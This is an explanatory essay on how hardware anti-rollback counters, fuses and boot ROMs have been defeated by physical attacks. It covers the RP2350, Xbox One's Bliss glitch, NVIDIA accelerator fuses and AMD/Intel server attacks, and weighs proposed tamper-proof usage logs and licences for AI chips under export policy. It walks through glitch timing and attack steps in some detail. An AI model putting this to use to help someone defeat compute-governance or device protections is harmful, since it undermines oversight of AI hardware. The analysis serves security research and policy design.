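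The attack was still not easy for a beginner. Bits and Bytes Security's *Reproducing the RP2350 OTP Power Glitch Attack* describes a spare-time project that took several months and succeeded on 25 January 2026. The author ruined a chip early on and then paid about €40 for two custom boards. The hardest problem was timing, because the interval between the reset and the reading of the antifuses varied with each start. The author solved it by timing the power cut from the moment the memory began to draw more current. The project deliberately used an A2 chip, so it did not test the repair.

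Raspberry Pi's second challenge does not test the repair either. It offers $20,000 for recovering an encryption key from measurements such as the chip's power consumption. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) reports that nobody had won after almost six months. The company then made the task easier by turning off some defences, and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026. One reader commented that the prize was too low to attract people with the necessary skills, though the first challenge also had no winner at first.

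### Safer ways to read a counter

**Varied guard values** would let the chip detect a stuck memory. If the RP2350 had alternated between 0x333333 and its bitwise inverse, 0xCCCCCC, a memory that kept returning one of them would have failed the next guard read. An attacker could still cut the power after one guard read and restore it before the next, so the chip should read very little in between. The guard values should also be harmless if the chip reads them as settings. Nobody appears to have published a test of varied guards, and Raspberry Pi has not said whether its repair uses them.

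Complementary encoding stores each value alongside a copy with every bit flipped, such as 1100 with 0011. A stuck memory returns 1100 twice and a cleared one returns 0000 twice, and the chip can reject both pairs because neither contains a value and its flipped copy. But a fuse counter can't use this code directly, because when the count rises from 1100 to 1110, the flipped copy has to change from 0011 to 0001, which would require restoring a burned fuse.

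A counter could instead burn a second copy from the other end:

| Count | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | 0001 |
| 2 | 1100 | 0011 |
| 3 | 1110 | 0111 |

If the memory returned 1100 for both copies, they would not match. The counter would have to avoid 0000 and 1111, which read the same forwards and backwards. The evidence for complementary storage of keys is that the ion-beam images could not distinguish the two cells in a pair, but the idea is still untested for counters.

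Repeated reads help only if the memory measures its fuses again each time. According to Bits and Bytes Security, the RP2350 makes 16 guard reads before it reads the critical settings, and Cullen's attack still worked. A chip should also read its log counter on demand before signing each report, not only at start-up, so that an attacker would have to repeat the fault every time. OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, reads some parts of its one-time-programmable memory on demand, and reads other parts once per power cycle and keeps them in registers, according to its documentation as hosted by OpenSecura.

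An internal power supply for the antifuses would remove the separate pin that Cullen used. Raspberry Pi's repaired chip keeps the same pins, so it does not test this idea. An internal supply alone would not be enough, because Hextree corrupted values read from the antifuses by using electromagnetic pulses, which need no connection to the supply.

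## 2013 to 2026: the Xbox One, which held for twelve years

Microsoft released the Xbox One on 22 November 2013, and for more than twelve years nobody publicly broke its boot process. Its designers had planned for many of the attacks that worked on other devices, including voltage glitches, replaced storage and firmware downgrades. In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented Bliss, an attack that takes over the boot ROM of the earliest model with two voltage glitches during a single startup. The console is the best evidence so far that hardware can resist attacks by its owner for a long time, although owners also had less reason to attack it than they had with most consoles.

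### Treating the owner as the attacker

Tony Chen, a Microsoft engineer, worked on the Xbox One's security from 2011 and explained the design in public talks in 2019. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) starts by assuming that the processor cannot trust any data it reads from flash memory, the hard drive or even working memory.

The firmware company 3mdeb published an attendee's notes on one of these talks in *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019). According to the notes, Microsoft sold consoles below cost and earned its money from games, so it regarded piracy as a threat to the whole business. Its designers assumed that an attacker could access every pin of the processor and imitate any other part of the console. They trusted only the processor's silicon, whose 28-nanometre features were too small for an owner to alter at a reasonable price.

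Microsoft defined a reasonable price for a hack as the price of ten games, about $600. An owner who paid more than that would have to pirate more than ten games to save money.

This limit works well against attacks that every owner has to carry out in full, such as opening the chip. It works less well when one person develops an attack and others copy it. If the research costs F, the parts for each console cost c, and n owners share the research, each of them pays:

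F/n + c

Suppose the research costs $200,000 and the parts cost $20. Ten owners would pay $20,020 each, but 10,000 owners would pay only $40.

The owner of an AI accelerator has no reason to keep the cost of an attack below Microsoft's limit, the price of ten games. Ion-beam imaging of the kind used on the RP2350 would cost nearly ten times that much, but this could still be little compared with the value of the computing job the owner wants to hide.

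### Revoking old firmware with fuses and keys

A separate security processor starts before the rest of the console. 3mdeb reports that it enforces both the revocation fuses and the anti-rollback check. Emily, Torus and tuxuser write in *Platform Security processor (AMD PSP)* that it sits on the same piece of silicon as the main processor and that only its own program can use its keys. When the console's operating system needs to open an encrypted package, it sends the header to the security processor and apparently gets back a key for that package alone. On the Xbox 360, by contrast, an owner who took over the hypervisor could read the console key.

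The keys also change with the firmware. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of Gaasedelen's conference talk, calls this a "morphing key tree". An owner who breaks one version can't use its keys to decrypt or run later updates and games. 3mdeb compares the design to RIoT, a Microsoft scheme that derives the key for each stage from the previous key and a hash of the next program. If K₁ is the current key and P₂ the next program, a scheme of this type computes:

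K₂ = f(K₁, hash(P₂))

The processor then makes K₁ inaccessible before P₂ runs. If the owner starts an old or altered version of P₂, its hash is different, so the processor derives a different K₂ and can't decrypt anything encrypted for the new version.

This is stronger than a version check alone, because a glitch can make a processor skip a comparison but can't supply a key that the processor never derived. A log counter could use the same method. If the key that signs the log depended on the firmware version, an owner who got old firmware to start still couldn't sign a log as the new version.

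The online service, Xbox Live, was another part of the defence. In crtasm's discussion thread about Bliss, a commenter called mike_hearn explains that the console proves to Microsoft's servers that it is genuine and runs approved software, a form of remote attestation. If Microsoft finds a flaw in any program that runs after the boot ROM, it can release an update and block consoles that have not installed it from the service. An owner can keep the flawed version but can't play online with it.

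None of this could repair the boot ROM. Chen called a bug there the only software mistake Microsoft couldn't recover from, according to *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, The CyberSec Guru's detailed second-hand account of Gaasedelen's talk.

### The boot ROM's defences

The boot ROM is about 64 kilobytes, of which only about 19 are executable code, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. Microsoft wrote it from scratch and kept it short enough to review thoroughly. Nobody is known to have found a software bug in it.

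Microsoft also expected glitching, which had defeated the Xbox 360. The table combines the defences that Semiconductor Engineering and The CyberSec Guru describe.

| Defence | How it works |
|---|---|
| No reset pin or slow clock | The owner can't use the signals that made the Xbox 360 glitch possible |
| No debugging outputs | Fuses turn off the status codes that would show how far the start has progressed |
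| Random delays | 37 pauses of varying length account for nearly half of about 300,000 instructions |
| Memory isolation | A memory protection unit divides memory into 12 regions and confines each part of the program to what it needs |
| Chained checks | 13 checkpoints update a running hash, and the console restarts if a step is missing |
| Error-correcting codes | Extra bits stored with each instruction reveal whether it changed on its way to the processor |
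| Two signatures | The next program needs a valid signature in each of two different systems, RSA and elliptic-curve |

The chained checks work against glitches that skip part of the program. In a simple version, the processor combines the number of each completed step, i, with the hash so far:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i)

If a glitch makes the processor jump from step 4 to step 6, every later hash is wrong, so the attacker would also have to corrupt the later comparisons.

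### Finding the right moment

When Gaasedelen began in early 2024, he had never glitched a device. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) notes that he had to develop new tools because he couldn't see what the processor was doing. He first recorded how much power it drew. Power draw changes with the processor's work, so he could recognise some stages of startup, including the random delays.

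Gaasedelen first defeated a fuse setting. About 2,000 instructions into startup, the boot ROM reads the fuses to determine whether to send out status codes. According to The CyberSec Guru, a voltage drop of 100 to 200 nanoseconds corrupted this step, and the codes appeared. The fuses were still burned, but the processor did not act on them. He could now follow the boot ROM's progress from the codes.

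He still needed a precise starting point for his timer. The signals he had used before varied by up to a millisecond, thousands of times longer than the glitch. Just before the boot ROM starts, the hardware reads three groups of fuses, and each reading causes a small dip in voltage. He timed from these dips instead, and the moment he wanted to hit then varied by only 175 nanoseconds.

Any chip that reads a fuse counter at a fixed point during startup may give an attacker a similar timing reference, as the RP2350 did.

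### Two glitches in one start

Gaasedelen first learned to redirect the processor with a single glitch, but the memory isolation confined him to the region for reading flash. He had to stop the isolation from taking effect, which required another glitch earlier in the same start. The complete attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker puts a prepared header for the next program in the console's flash memory.
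2. The boot ROM sets up its 12 memory regions in a loop. A glitch breaks the loop, and the processor skips the instruction that turns on the isolation.
3. The boot ROM copies the header into internal memory. When the copy ends, the processor should restore its registers, including the address at which to continue. A second glitch corrupts this step, so it continues at an address taken from the attacker's data.
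4. That address leads to a short program in the header itself. Because the isolation is off, this program can give itself full control of the security processor.

The skipped set-up presumably lay between two checkpoints, so the running hash did not reveal it.

The attack succeeds before the processor checks any signature or derives the keys that depend on the firmware version. The attacker can therefore read the fuses, decrypt every later boot stage and run unsigned code at every level of the system, regardless of the anti-rollback fuses.

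### How long a successful start takes

Each glitch works about 1% of the time, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Both therefore work in about one start in 10,000, so the attacker needs 10,000 attempts on average. For a 95% chance of success, the number is about 30,000. The time depends on how quickly the console can restart:

| Seconds per attempt | Average time | Time for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
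| 0.1 | 17 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 1 | 2.8 hours | 8.3 hours |
| 2 | 5.6 hours | 17 hours |
| 5 | 14 hours | 42 hours |

The CyberSec Guru reports that the attack took between one and 30 minutes in practice. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, each attempt can last at most 0.18 seconds for the average to be 30 minutes. Attempts could be that short, because both glitches come very early in startup and the console need not start any further. If attempts take longer, the glitches must work more than 1% of the time. At one second per attempt, each glitch would have to work about 2.4% of the time for the attack to average 30 minutes.

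These figures apply only after the attacker has found the right settings. Each search took between 100,000 and several million restarts, and a million restarts at one second each take 11.6 days. Turning off the memory isolation changed the timing of the later glitch, so Gaasedelen had to search for it again. The constant rewriting wore out several of his flash chips.

A lifetime limit on failed starts would make such a search much harder. If a chip shut down for good after 1,000 failures, an attacker with perfect settings would have this chance of success per chip:

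1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

Finding the settings with a million restarts would use up 1,000 chips. But with this limit, a faulty power supply could also destroy a chip. The limit would need circuitry that the owner can't glitch or, as happened with the Xbox 360's limit, reprogram.

### Later models, and events since March 2026

Bliss works only on early consoles of the original 2013 design. By the end of 2014, Microsoft had turned on circuits that detect sudden voltage drops, according to The CyberSec Guru. Later models, starting with the Xbox One S, also use separate processors for the reset and for security. Microsoft made the first of these improvements more than eleven years before anyone published an attack that they guard against, but the consoles it had already sold remained vulnerable.

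The newer protection may also have a weakness. According to a commenter on Hacker News, Gaasedelen suggested that an attacker could glitch the step that decides whether to turn the detectors on. This would resemble his attack on the status codes, but Gaasedelen has not tried it.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a modchip based on Bliss, independently repeated the attack or extended it to a later model. TechSpot mentions speculation about a modchip. The parts would be cheap because the attack needs little more than a small microcontroller. A commenter in another Hacker News discussion thought a modchip unlikely because selling it would be illegal in the United States and it would work only on the 2013 consoles.

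Bliss does not necessarily give owners access to Xbox Live either. As mike_hearn points out in crtasm's thread, a hacked console might pass as an unmodified one, but Microsoft can still tell that it is a 2013 model. An inspector of AI chips could likewise stop accepting signatures from a chip model with a known flaw.

AI tools are making this kind of research easier. Gaasedelen used them to build software copies of the boot ROM and its surroundings so he could simulate attacks without more test equipment. Barr (2026) reports in *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles, Xbox Says the One to Mod* that by October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to modify consoles and move old games to phones and browsers. Microsoft responded by founding a division, Xbox Labs, to explore the new technology.

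### Good engineering or weak motive

Many people credit the console's long survival to hackers' lack of interest. Most of its games were also available for PCs, where they were easier to copy and often ran better. Microsoft also offered an official developer mode in which owners could run home-made programs and emulators of older consoles. Commenters on Hacker News recall paying about $20 for it and say it later became free. One, in a discussion about modchips, remembers a Microsoft developer saying the mode was meant to deter hacking. It gave hobbyists most of what they wanted from a jailbreak, which left piracy as the main reason to attack the console.

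Gaasedelen had neither motive. He told his audience that he no longer played video games and wanted to help people preserve and repair old consoles.

Others dispute that nobody tried. One Hacker News commenter writes that the people who broke the Xbox 360 badly wanted to attack its successor but were "outgunned". An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but an earlier exploit called Collateral Damage supports it. One of its developers, landr0id, says in crtasm's thread that it included an attack on an operating system's kernel but never reached HostOS, the console's most privileged system. The separation between the systems limited the damage.

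It did not protect the games. Other hackers used the exploit to make decrypted copies of them, and volunteers later got the console's edition of *Minecraft* running on PCs. The twelve-year record therefore covers the boot process and HostOS, not everything Microsoft wanted to protect.

Sony's PlayStation 4 came out in the same year as the Xbox One, but Kotaku dates its jailbreak to 2016, ten years before Bliss. In December 2016, a speaker at 33C3, a hacker congress in Germany, gave a talk on breaking into the console, *Console Hacking 2016* (2016). Chen nevertheless wrote in his 2019 abstract that hackers had not cracked either console to enable piracy or cheating.

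One difference between the consoles was how they protected working memory. fail0verflow's *PS4 Aux Hax 1* describes how the hackers could copy a PlayStation 4 companion chip's operating system out of the chip's working memory. The Xbox One's designers assumed that owners would try to read that kind of memory, and the console kept games encrypted there.

The PlayStation 4 was also a more attractive target. It outsold the Xbox One two to one, and Sony offered ordinary owners no comparable way to run their own programs. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the Xbox One's survival was due to its engineering.

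Bliss had no previous experience of glitching and needed about two years to develop the attack, though he had Chen's talk to guide him and AI tools that earlier hackers lacked. The engineering explains why the attack took years of skilled work, and weak motive probably explains why nobody finished it sooner. For an accelerator whose owner has a strong reason to rewrite its log, two years of one specialist's time is a better guide than the twelve years the console lasted.

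## 2021 to 2026: AI accelerators, their fuses and the proposed usage logs

NVIDIA's AI accelerators already contain much of what a usage-log counter would need, including a boot ROM, a device key and fuses that record firmware versions. No maker appears to sell an accelerator with one. Researchers have proposed several related designs since 2023, and the US Congress is considering a narrower rule on tracking the location of exported chips. Owners and researchers have defeated comparable protections in graphics cards and servers, using free software or equipment costing less than $1,000.

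### Version fuses in NVIDIA's processors

Much of the public detail about these fuses comes from the open-source Linux driver. The Linux kernel document *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* explains that NVIDIA's graphics processors contain small control processors called Falcons. In the Ampere generation, the boot ROM of one Falcon verifies a program called Booter, which verifies the firmware that manages the rest of the chip.

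A Booter file can carry several signatures, and the Linux kernel's driver code shows how the driver chooses among them. It reads a version number b from the chip's fuses and another, v, from the file, then takes the signature at position v − b, counting from zero. For a file with v = 3:

| Version in the fuses (b) | Position (v − b) | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Uses the third signature |
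| 2 | 1 | Uses the second signature |
| 3 | 0 | Uses the first signature |
| 4 | −1 | Reports an error and stops |

If the fuses read 0, the driver uses the last signature in the file.

Owners can edit an open-source driver, so the error message alone would not stop a downgrade. But the boot ROM verifies the firmware's signature, and presumably accepts only one made for the version in the chip's fuses. Old firmware has no signature for a higher version.

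Each of three engines on the chip has 16 version registers, according to another part of the Linux kernel's driver. The version is the position of the highest set bit, so 0011 means 2, while 0111 and 0100 both mean 3. A lower fuse that fails to burn therefore does not change the version, but misreading the highest burned fuse as unburned lowers it.

The later Hopper and Blackwell generations, which include the H100 accelerator, have a dedicated security processor. According to the Linux kernel's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, this processor starts from its own boot ROM and verifies the next program before any other firmware runs. NVIDIA also burns a unique private key into each H100, which the chip uses to sign attestation reports.

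Some of the H100's protection lies outside the accelerator chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) quotes a product brief describing a separate device that authenticates the accelerator's firmware and provides rollback protection.

NVIDIA allows some firmware downgrades, and its *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* has a section on forcing one. But servers in NVIDIA's Secure AI mode can't return from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier, according to the *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*. It is unclear whether a fuse enforces this restriction.

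NVIDIA has published more about its automotive chips, where the required version of NVIDIA's own firmware is the sum of two numbers. NVIDIA burns the first into fuses at the factory in ordinary binary, so seven fuses can hold any value from 0 to 127. The second can rise after the sale and uses a thermometer code of 16 or 32 fuses. A chip with a factory value of 5 and two fuses burned after the sale requires version 7.

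The Falcon firmware on these automotive chips checks its own version, as the Switch's bootloaders do, so a signed release without the check would let someone bypass the fuses.

### Where a log counter could keep its number

A log counter has to keep its value when the power is off. Flash memory can do this and is rewritable, but designers can't readily build it into a leading accelerator. Flash stores charge behind an insulating layer, which requires high voltages and extra manufacturing steps. Chipmakers generally put flash on the same chip as a processor only in processes down to about 28 or 22 nanometres, while leading accelerators use processes of around 4 nanometres. The remaining options are fuses, flash on a separate chip, or memory that loses its contents without power.

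Fuses are scarce. Petrie's 2024 paper concerns licences, each of which lets a chip run for a set number of clock cycles, and guesses that an accelerator might have tens or hundreds of fuses to spare for counting them. The paper's example licence covers 10^15 cycles. At two billion cycles per second, it lasts:

10^15 / (2 × 10^9) = 500,000 seconds, or 5.8 days

One hundred fuses would then last about 19 months. For them to last five years, each would have to cover 18 days, and the owner of a chip with a log counter could roll the log back by up to 18 days of use.

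A designer could add more fuses to a new chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, estimates that daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 antifuses. A usage counter that advanced every hour would need 43,800 over the same period.

Flash memory suits a fast-rising count better than fuses do. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes reserving fuses for rare events and describes a counter that runs in ordinary working memory. The chip would copy the counter's value to flash every hour, and a capacitor would store enough energy for one last copy when the power fails.

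A chip without the capacitor could round its count up to the next hour each time it starts. Suppose power fails after 100 hours and 40 minutes of use, when the last saved value is 100. The chip restarts at 101. This overstates use by 20 minutes, but it stops owners from hiding use by cutting the power. The log would need an entry for the restart, or its length would no longer match the counter.

Since the flash would be on another chip, an owner could try to block or forge the messages between the two chips, as Werling and colleagues did on laptops. Apple's counter lockboxes for iPhone passcodes show how to make this harder.

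Licences can work even if the chip's memory is erased when it loses power. In Petrie's 2025 design, each loss of power sets the chip's allowance to zero, and the chip then needs a new licence tied to a fresh nonce, so the owner has no old state to restore. Erasing a usage log, however, would help an owner hide past use, unless an inspector kept the earlier entries and treated each loss of power as a gap the owner had to explain.

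### From usage snapshots to licences

Yonadav Shavit proposed something close to a usage log in 2023. Firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the neural network in each chip's memory, and inspectors would compare the snapshots from a sample of chips with the owner's account of its training runs. They would not need to examine every chip. If a hidden training run used 10% of an owner's chips, a random sample of 40 would miss all of them with a probability of:

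0.9^40 ≈ 1.5%

This holds only if the owner can't erase or replace the snapshots.

The next proposals focused more on licences. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers, proposes a security module that blocks an accelerator from operating unless it has up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, a current licence. It estimates that development would take between 18 months and four years. Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND also proposed licences.

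Petrie worked out a version that NVIDIA might be able to install through a firmware update:

1. The regulator signs a licence that names one chip and has a number higher than the last.
2. The chip verifies the signature and records the number as used.
3. It counts clock cycles and stops when the allowance runs out.

The second step needs rollback protection, or the owner could reuse one licence forever. Petrie therefore recommends keeping the number in the same kind of counter as the firmware version. A regulator should also ask for attestation that each chip has raised its version count, because installing new firmware does not by itself prevent the chip from running the old firmware again.

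An owner could make the count wrong without rolling it back, by tampering with the wires that carry the meter's signal. Kulp and colleagues suggest comparing readings from several meters. Petrie adds that a mismatch needs a penalty, such as cancelling the rest of the licence. O'Gara and colleagues note that today's performance counters can't serve as the meter, because users can reset them.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a "guarantee processor" that would observe the accelerator's work and check it against agreed rules. A sealed enclosure would protect both the processor and the accelerator. If an agreement covers only past use, the enclosure only has to show an inspector whether someone has opened it. To enforce limits on future use, it has to disable the accelerator before an attacker can get around the rules.

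Fuses could carry out that penalty. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which opening the enclosure erases the chip's signing key and can also burn enough fuses to disable the accelerator permanently. An owner who opened it to clear the usage log would lose the accelerator too.

Based on Petrie and Aarne's figures, new hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to matter. They allow one to four years to change the leading designs and estimate another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the previous generation stops being useful for frontier AI.

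Petrie's 2025 design tries to remove the single point of failure by putting thousands of small locks on one chip. Each controls some essential function, such as routing data, and checks licences independently. A lock needs about 40,000 transistors. On an H100, which has 80 billion, 10,000 locks would take up:

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

An attacker who glitched one lock would gain almost nothing. A possible weakness is that all the locks share a power supply, so one voltage drop could affect many of them. Petrie proposes having the locks run their checks at different times.

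Unlike a log counter, these locks hold no secret key for an attacker to extract. Petrie also describes a variant that counts licences in antifuses, and warns that an attacker might disable the high-voltage source that writes them. Xbox 360 owners did this by removing a resistor.

### Phones as a precedent, and the problem of physical attack

Several proposals cite existing products as evidence that the technology works. CNAS points out that the iPhone prevents its owner from installing unauthorised applications, that Google verifies the chips in its own data centres, and that some video games use the TPM, a computer's security chip, to counter cheating. A later CNAS primer (2024) gives the same examples.

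The iPhone is a weaker precedent than this suggests, because owners have used boot ROM exploits to run software that Apple did not approve. Google's case also differs, because Google owns the chips it checks and has no reason to falsify the results.

CNAS acknowledges that makers do not typically design commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It recommends a public prize for finding security flaws in today's AI chips, similar to the one that exposed flaws in Raspberry Pi's RP2350.

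Petrie assumes different opponents in the two papers. Petrie accepts that physical attacks could defeat the 2024 firmware design, and relies on their being hard to repeat on thousands of chips. The 2025 design is meant to stop a secret project with a budget of $1 billion and, ideally, to stop a government too.

Sealed enclosures have the best record among the proposed defences. IBM and Private Machines sell four devices with the highest rating under the US government's security standard for such hardware. Petrie and Aarne know of no publicly reported break of these devices, though attackers broke an older IBM device. But O'Gara and colleagues note that much hardware security research concerns low-power chips, such as those in smart cards. An accelerator draws hundreds of watts, and its enclosure must release that heat without giving attackers a way in. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*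 (2024) lists the conflict between tamper protection and the practical needs of AI hardware as unsolved.

### NVIDIA's objections and the Chip Security Act

US policy has so far focused on chip smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a mechanism for detecting smuggling.

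The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists the mechanisms that would qualify:

- regular audits at the approved destination
- regular certification by a US-headquartered company that it still controls the chips
- location checks using signals to a trusted server
- other methods that the responsible cabinet secretary approves

In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be unannounced, so an owner could hide things beforehand. Inspections of a usage log would have the same problem.

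For a location check, a server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its device key. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light, at about 300,000 kilometres per second. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most this far away:

300,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,500 kilometres

An owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up. O'Gara and colleagues explain that to fake a nearby location, the owner would have to extract the key and use it to reply from another machine.

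NVIDIA's public position, as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In August 2025, the company argued that a built-in way to disable a chip would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit. It cited the Clipper chip, a failed US government project of the 1990s that built official access into telephone encryption.

The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, replies that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip's operation. That wording also appears to exclude compulsory licences. NVIDIA's objection is weaker against a counter that only keeps records, although an automatic penalty for tampering would be a kind of kill switch.

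The industry also disputes whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that NVIDIA had privately told him it could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that NVIDIA did not put this in writing and did not respond to questions about his account.

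The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. In July the bill was due to be added to the Senate's annual defence bill, along with two other chip-export bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 18 November Rehman wrote that negotiations on the Chip Security Act were continuing and that the final text was due in December. None of the mechanisms listed in the 2025 draft is a usage log.

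### The mining limiter and the transplanted chips

NVIDIA has tried to restrict how owners use its processors before. In February 2021 it released the GeForce RTX 3060 graphics card with a limiter that roughly halved the card's speed when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. NVIDIA wanted to keep miners from buying up cards meant for video games. It said that nobody could remove the limit because the driver, chip and firmware authenticated one another.

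Within weeks, NVIDIA accidentally published a test driver that lacked the limit. It withdrew the driver, but owners who had a copy could keep using it because it was properly signed and the cards had no way to reject it later. NVIDIA then sold cards with a revised limiter, on which that driver did not restore full speed.

In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full mining speed on most of the newer cards as well. The software was free and required no hardware changes. The limiter had lasted about 15 months against miners who lost money every day it worked.

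The limiter also had to recognise one kind of computation while the owner controlled the software, which is difficult. Petrie's licences avoid this problem by counting clock cycles, whatever the chip is computing. A log that recorded the type of job would face the same problem.

Other owners kept the processor but changed the hardware around it. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI data centres. Workshops in China took the processors and memory chips off GeForce RTX 4090 cards and soldered them to new boards that fit into servers. Later versions had twice the original memory, and the work was cheap enough to do as a business.

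The processors worked on the new boards, so the workshops apparently did not need to extract a key or forge a signature. The failed assumption was that a chip would stay on the board NVIDIA sold it on. A log counter elsewhere on the board would stay behind when the accelerator moved, while one in the accelerator's own fuses would move with it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing, in which components compare identifiers and do not work in a new combination.

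### Attacks on server processors

Data-centre servers also have protections against their operators. In confidential computing, a processor encrypts a customer's data in memory and signs an attestation that it is doing so, which spares the customer from having to trust the data centre. The signing key has to stay secret even from someone with physical access to the machine, as it would in a usage-log counter.

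In 2021 researchers at the Technical University of Berlin attacked the security processor inside AMD's Epyc server chips. They used a voltage glitch to make its boot ROM accept their own signing key, which let them run any firmware. The equipment was inexpensive, and the attack worked on all three generations of Epyc chips then available. AMD couldn't fix the boot ROM in chips it had already sold.

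The researchers also read the secrets from which the chip derives its attestation keys. On the newest generation, AMD ties each key to a firmware version to stop anyone from passing off old firmware as new. The Xbox One uses a similar idea. But the researchers gained control before the chip derived these keys, so they could compute the key for any version. If a chip signed its usage log this way, an attacker with the same access could forge a report that appeared to come from fully updated firmware, even if the chip had never run it.

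Later attacks went through the server's memory. The table gives three of them, with the costs that their developers reported.

| Attack | Published | Equipment | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024 | About $10 | A memory module reports its true size |
| Battering RAM | October 2025 | Less than $50 | A module that passes a check at start-up behaves the same way afterwards |
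| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Less than $1,000 | Nobody can observe the traffic to the newest type of memory at a reasonable cost |

BadRAM let an attacker restore old encrypted data and make an altered system on an AMD server pass attestation. AMD responded with a firmware update that checks the memory at start-up. Battering RAM got past such checks with a small circuit that changes its behaviour after start-up, and it also worked against Intel's protection.

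These servers encrypted their memory but did not check that the data they read back was the latest version. Apple's Secure Enclave makes that check, but doing the same for a server's much larger memory would slow the server down. Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 attacks by saying that they do not promise protection against this kind of physical access.

TEE.fail bears most directly on AI accelerators. Its developers observed the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The same data at the same address always produced the same ciphertext, which revealed enough for them to recover attestation keys.

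An accelerator's own memory is harder to reach because it shares a package with the chip. But NVIDIA's confidential computing also depends on the server's main processor. Using a key stolen from that processor, the TEE.fail team could run AI jobs unprotected and still present attestation that the protection was on. They did not have to attack the accelerator itself. Before the attack, Petrie and Aarne noted that NVIDIA did not claim to withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

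## What the record predicts for log counters facing determined owners

No log counter is on sale, so a forecast has to start from similar devices. The table lists fourteen of them in order of release. "Years held" is the number of years from the first sale to the first public attack that bypassed a version check, a usage count, or the fuses and keys behind one.

| Device | On sale from | First public defeat | Years held | Attack route | Cost per unit | Repaired in later models? |
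|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360, update counter | Nov 2005 | 2007 | About 2 | Guess a hash by timing the check | No published figure | Yes, with a new bootloader |
| iPhone 4S | Oct 2011 | Sept 2019 | 8.0 | Run code before the check | A microcontroller board | Yes, from the A12 chip |
| Wii U, fuse reading | Nov 2012 | Apr 2023 | 10.4 | Corrupt the fuse reading | A $4 board | None known |
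| iPhone 5c, passcode count | Sept 2013 | Sept 2016 | 3.0 | Replace the storage | Under $100 | Yes |
| Xbox One | Nov 2013 | Mar 2026 | 12.3 | Glitch the boot ROM, then run code before the check | A small microcontroller | Yes, by the end of 2014 |
| Xbox One S | Aug 2016 | None | 10.3 so far | – | – | – |
| Switch | Mar 2017 | Apr 2018 | 1.1 | Run code before the check | A USB cable | Yes |
| iPhone 8 | Sept 2017 | Sept 2019 | 2.0 | Run code before the check | A USB cable | Yes, from the A12 chip |
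| Switch, repaired version | Mid-2018 | 2020 | About 2 | Corrupt the check | A modchip built on a $1 controller | Reportedly, in the Switch 2 |
| iPhone XS | Sept 2018 | June 2026 | 7.7 | Run code before the check | A microcontroller board | Yes, from the A14 chip |
| iPhone 12, boot ROM | Oct 2020 | None | 6.1 so far | – | – | – |
| AMD Epyc Milan | 2021 | 2021 | Under 1 | Corrupt the check, then extract the key | Inexpensive glitching tools | Not known |
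| RP2350 | Aug 2024 | Jan 2025 | 0.4 | Corrupt the fuse reading | A home-made glitching tool | Yes, in July 2025 |
| Switch 2, boot ROM | June 2025 | None | 1.5 so far | – | – | – |

Of the twelve devices here that went on sale at least four years ago, six were broken within four years of release. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an older accelerator stays useful for frontier AI for roughly the same period. The choice of devices affects this result, though, because a single exploit broke both the iPhone 4S and the iPhone 8.

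The dates also run late, because they record publication, and hackers had found some of these flaws, such as the Switch's, earlier.

Devices that few people attack look stronger than they are. The blog post *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026) argues that this was true of the Xbox One, and it may also be true of the counters inside today's processors. O'Gara and colleagues warn that these counters would become much bigger targets if governments relied on them.

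### First reading: owners win in the end

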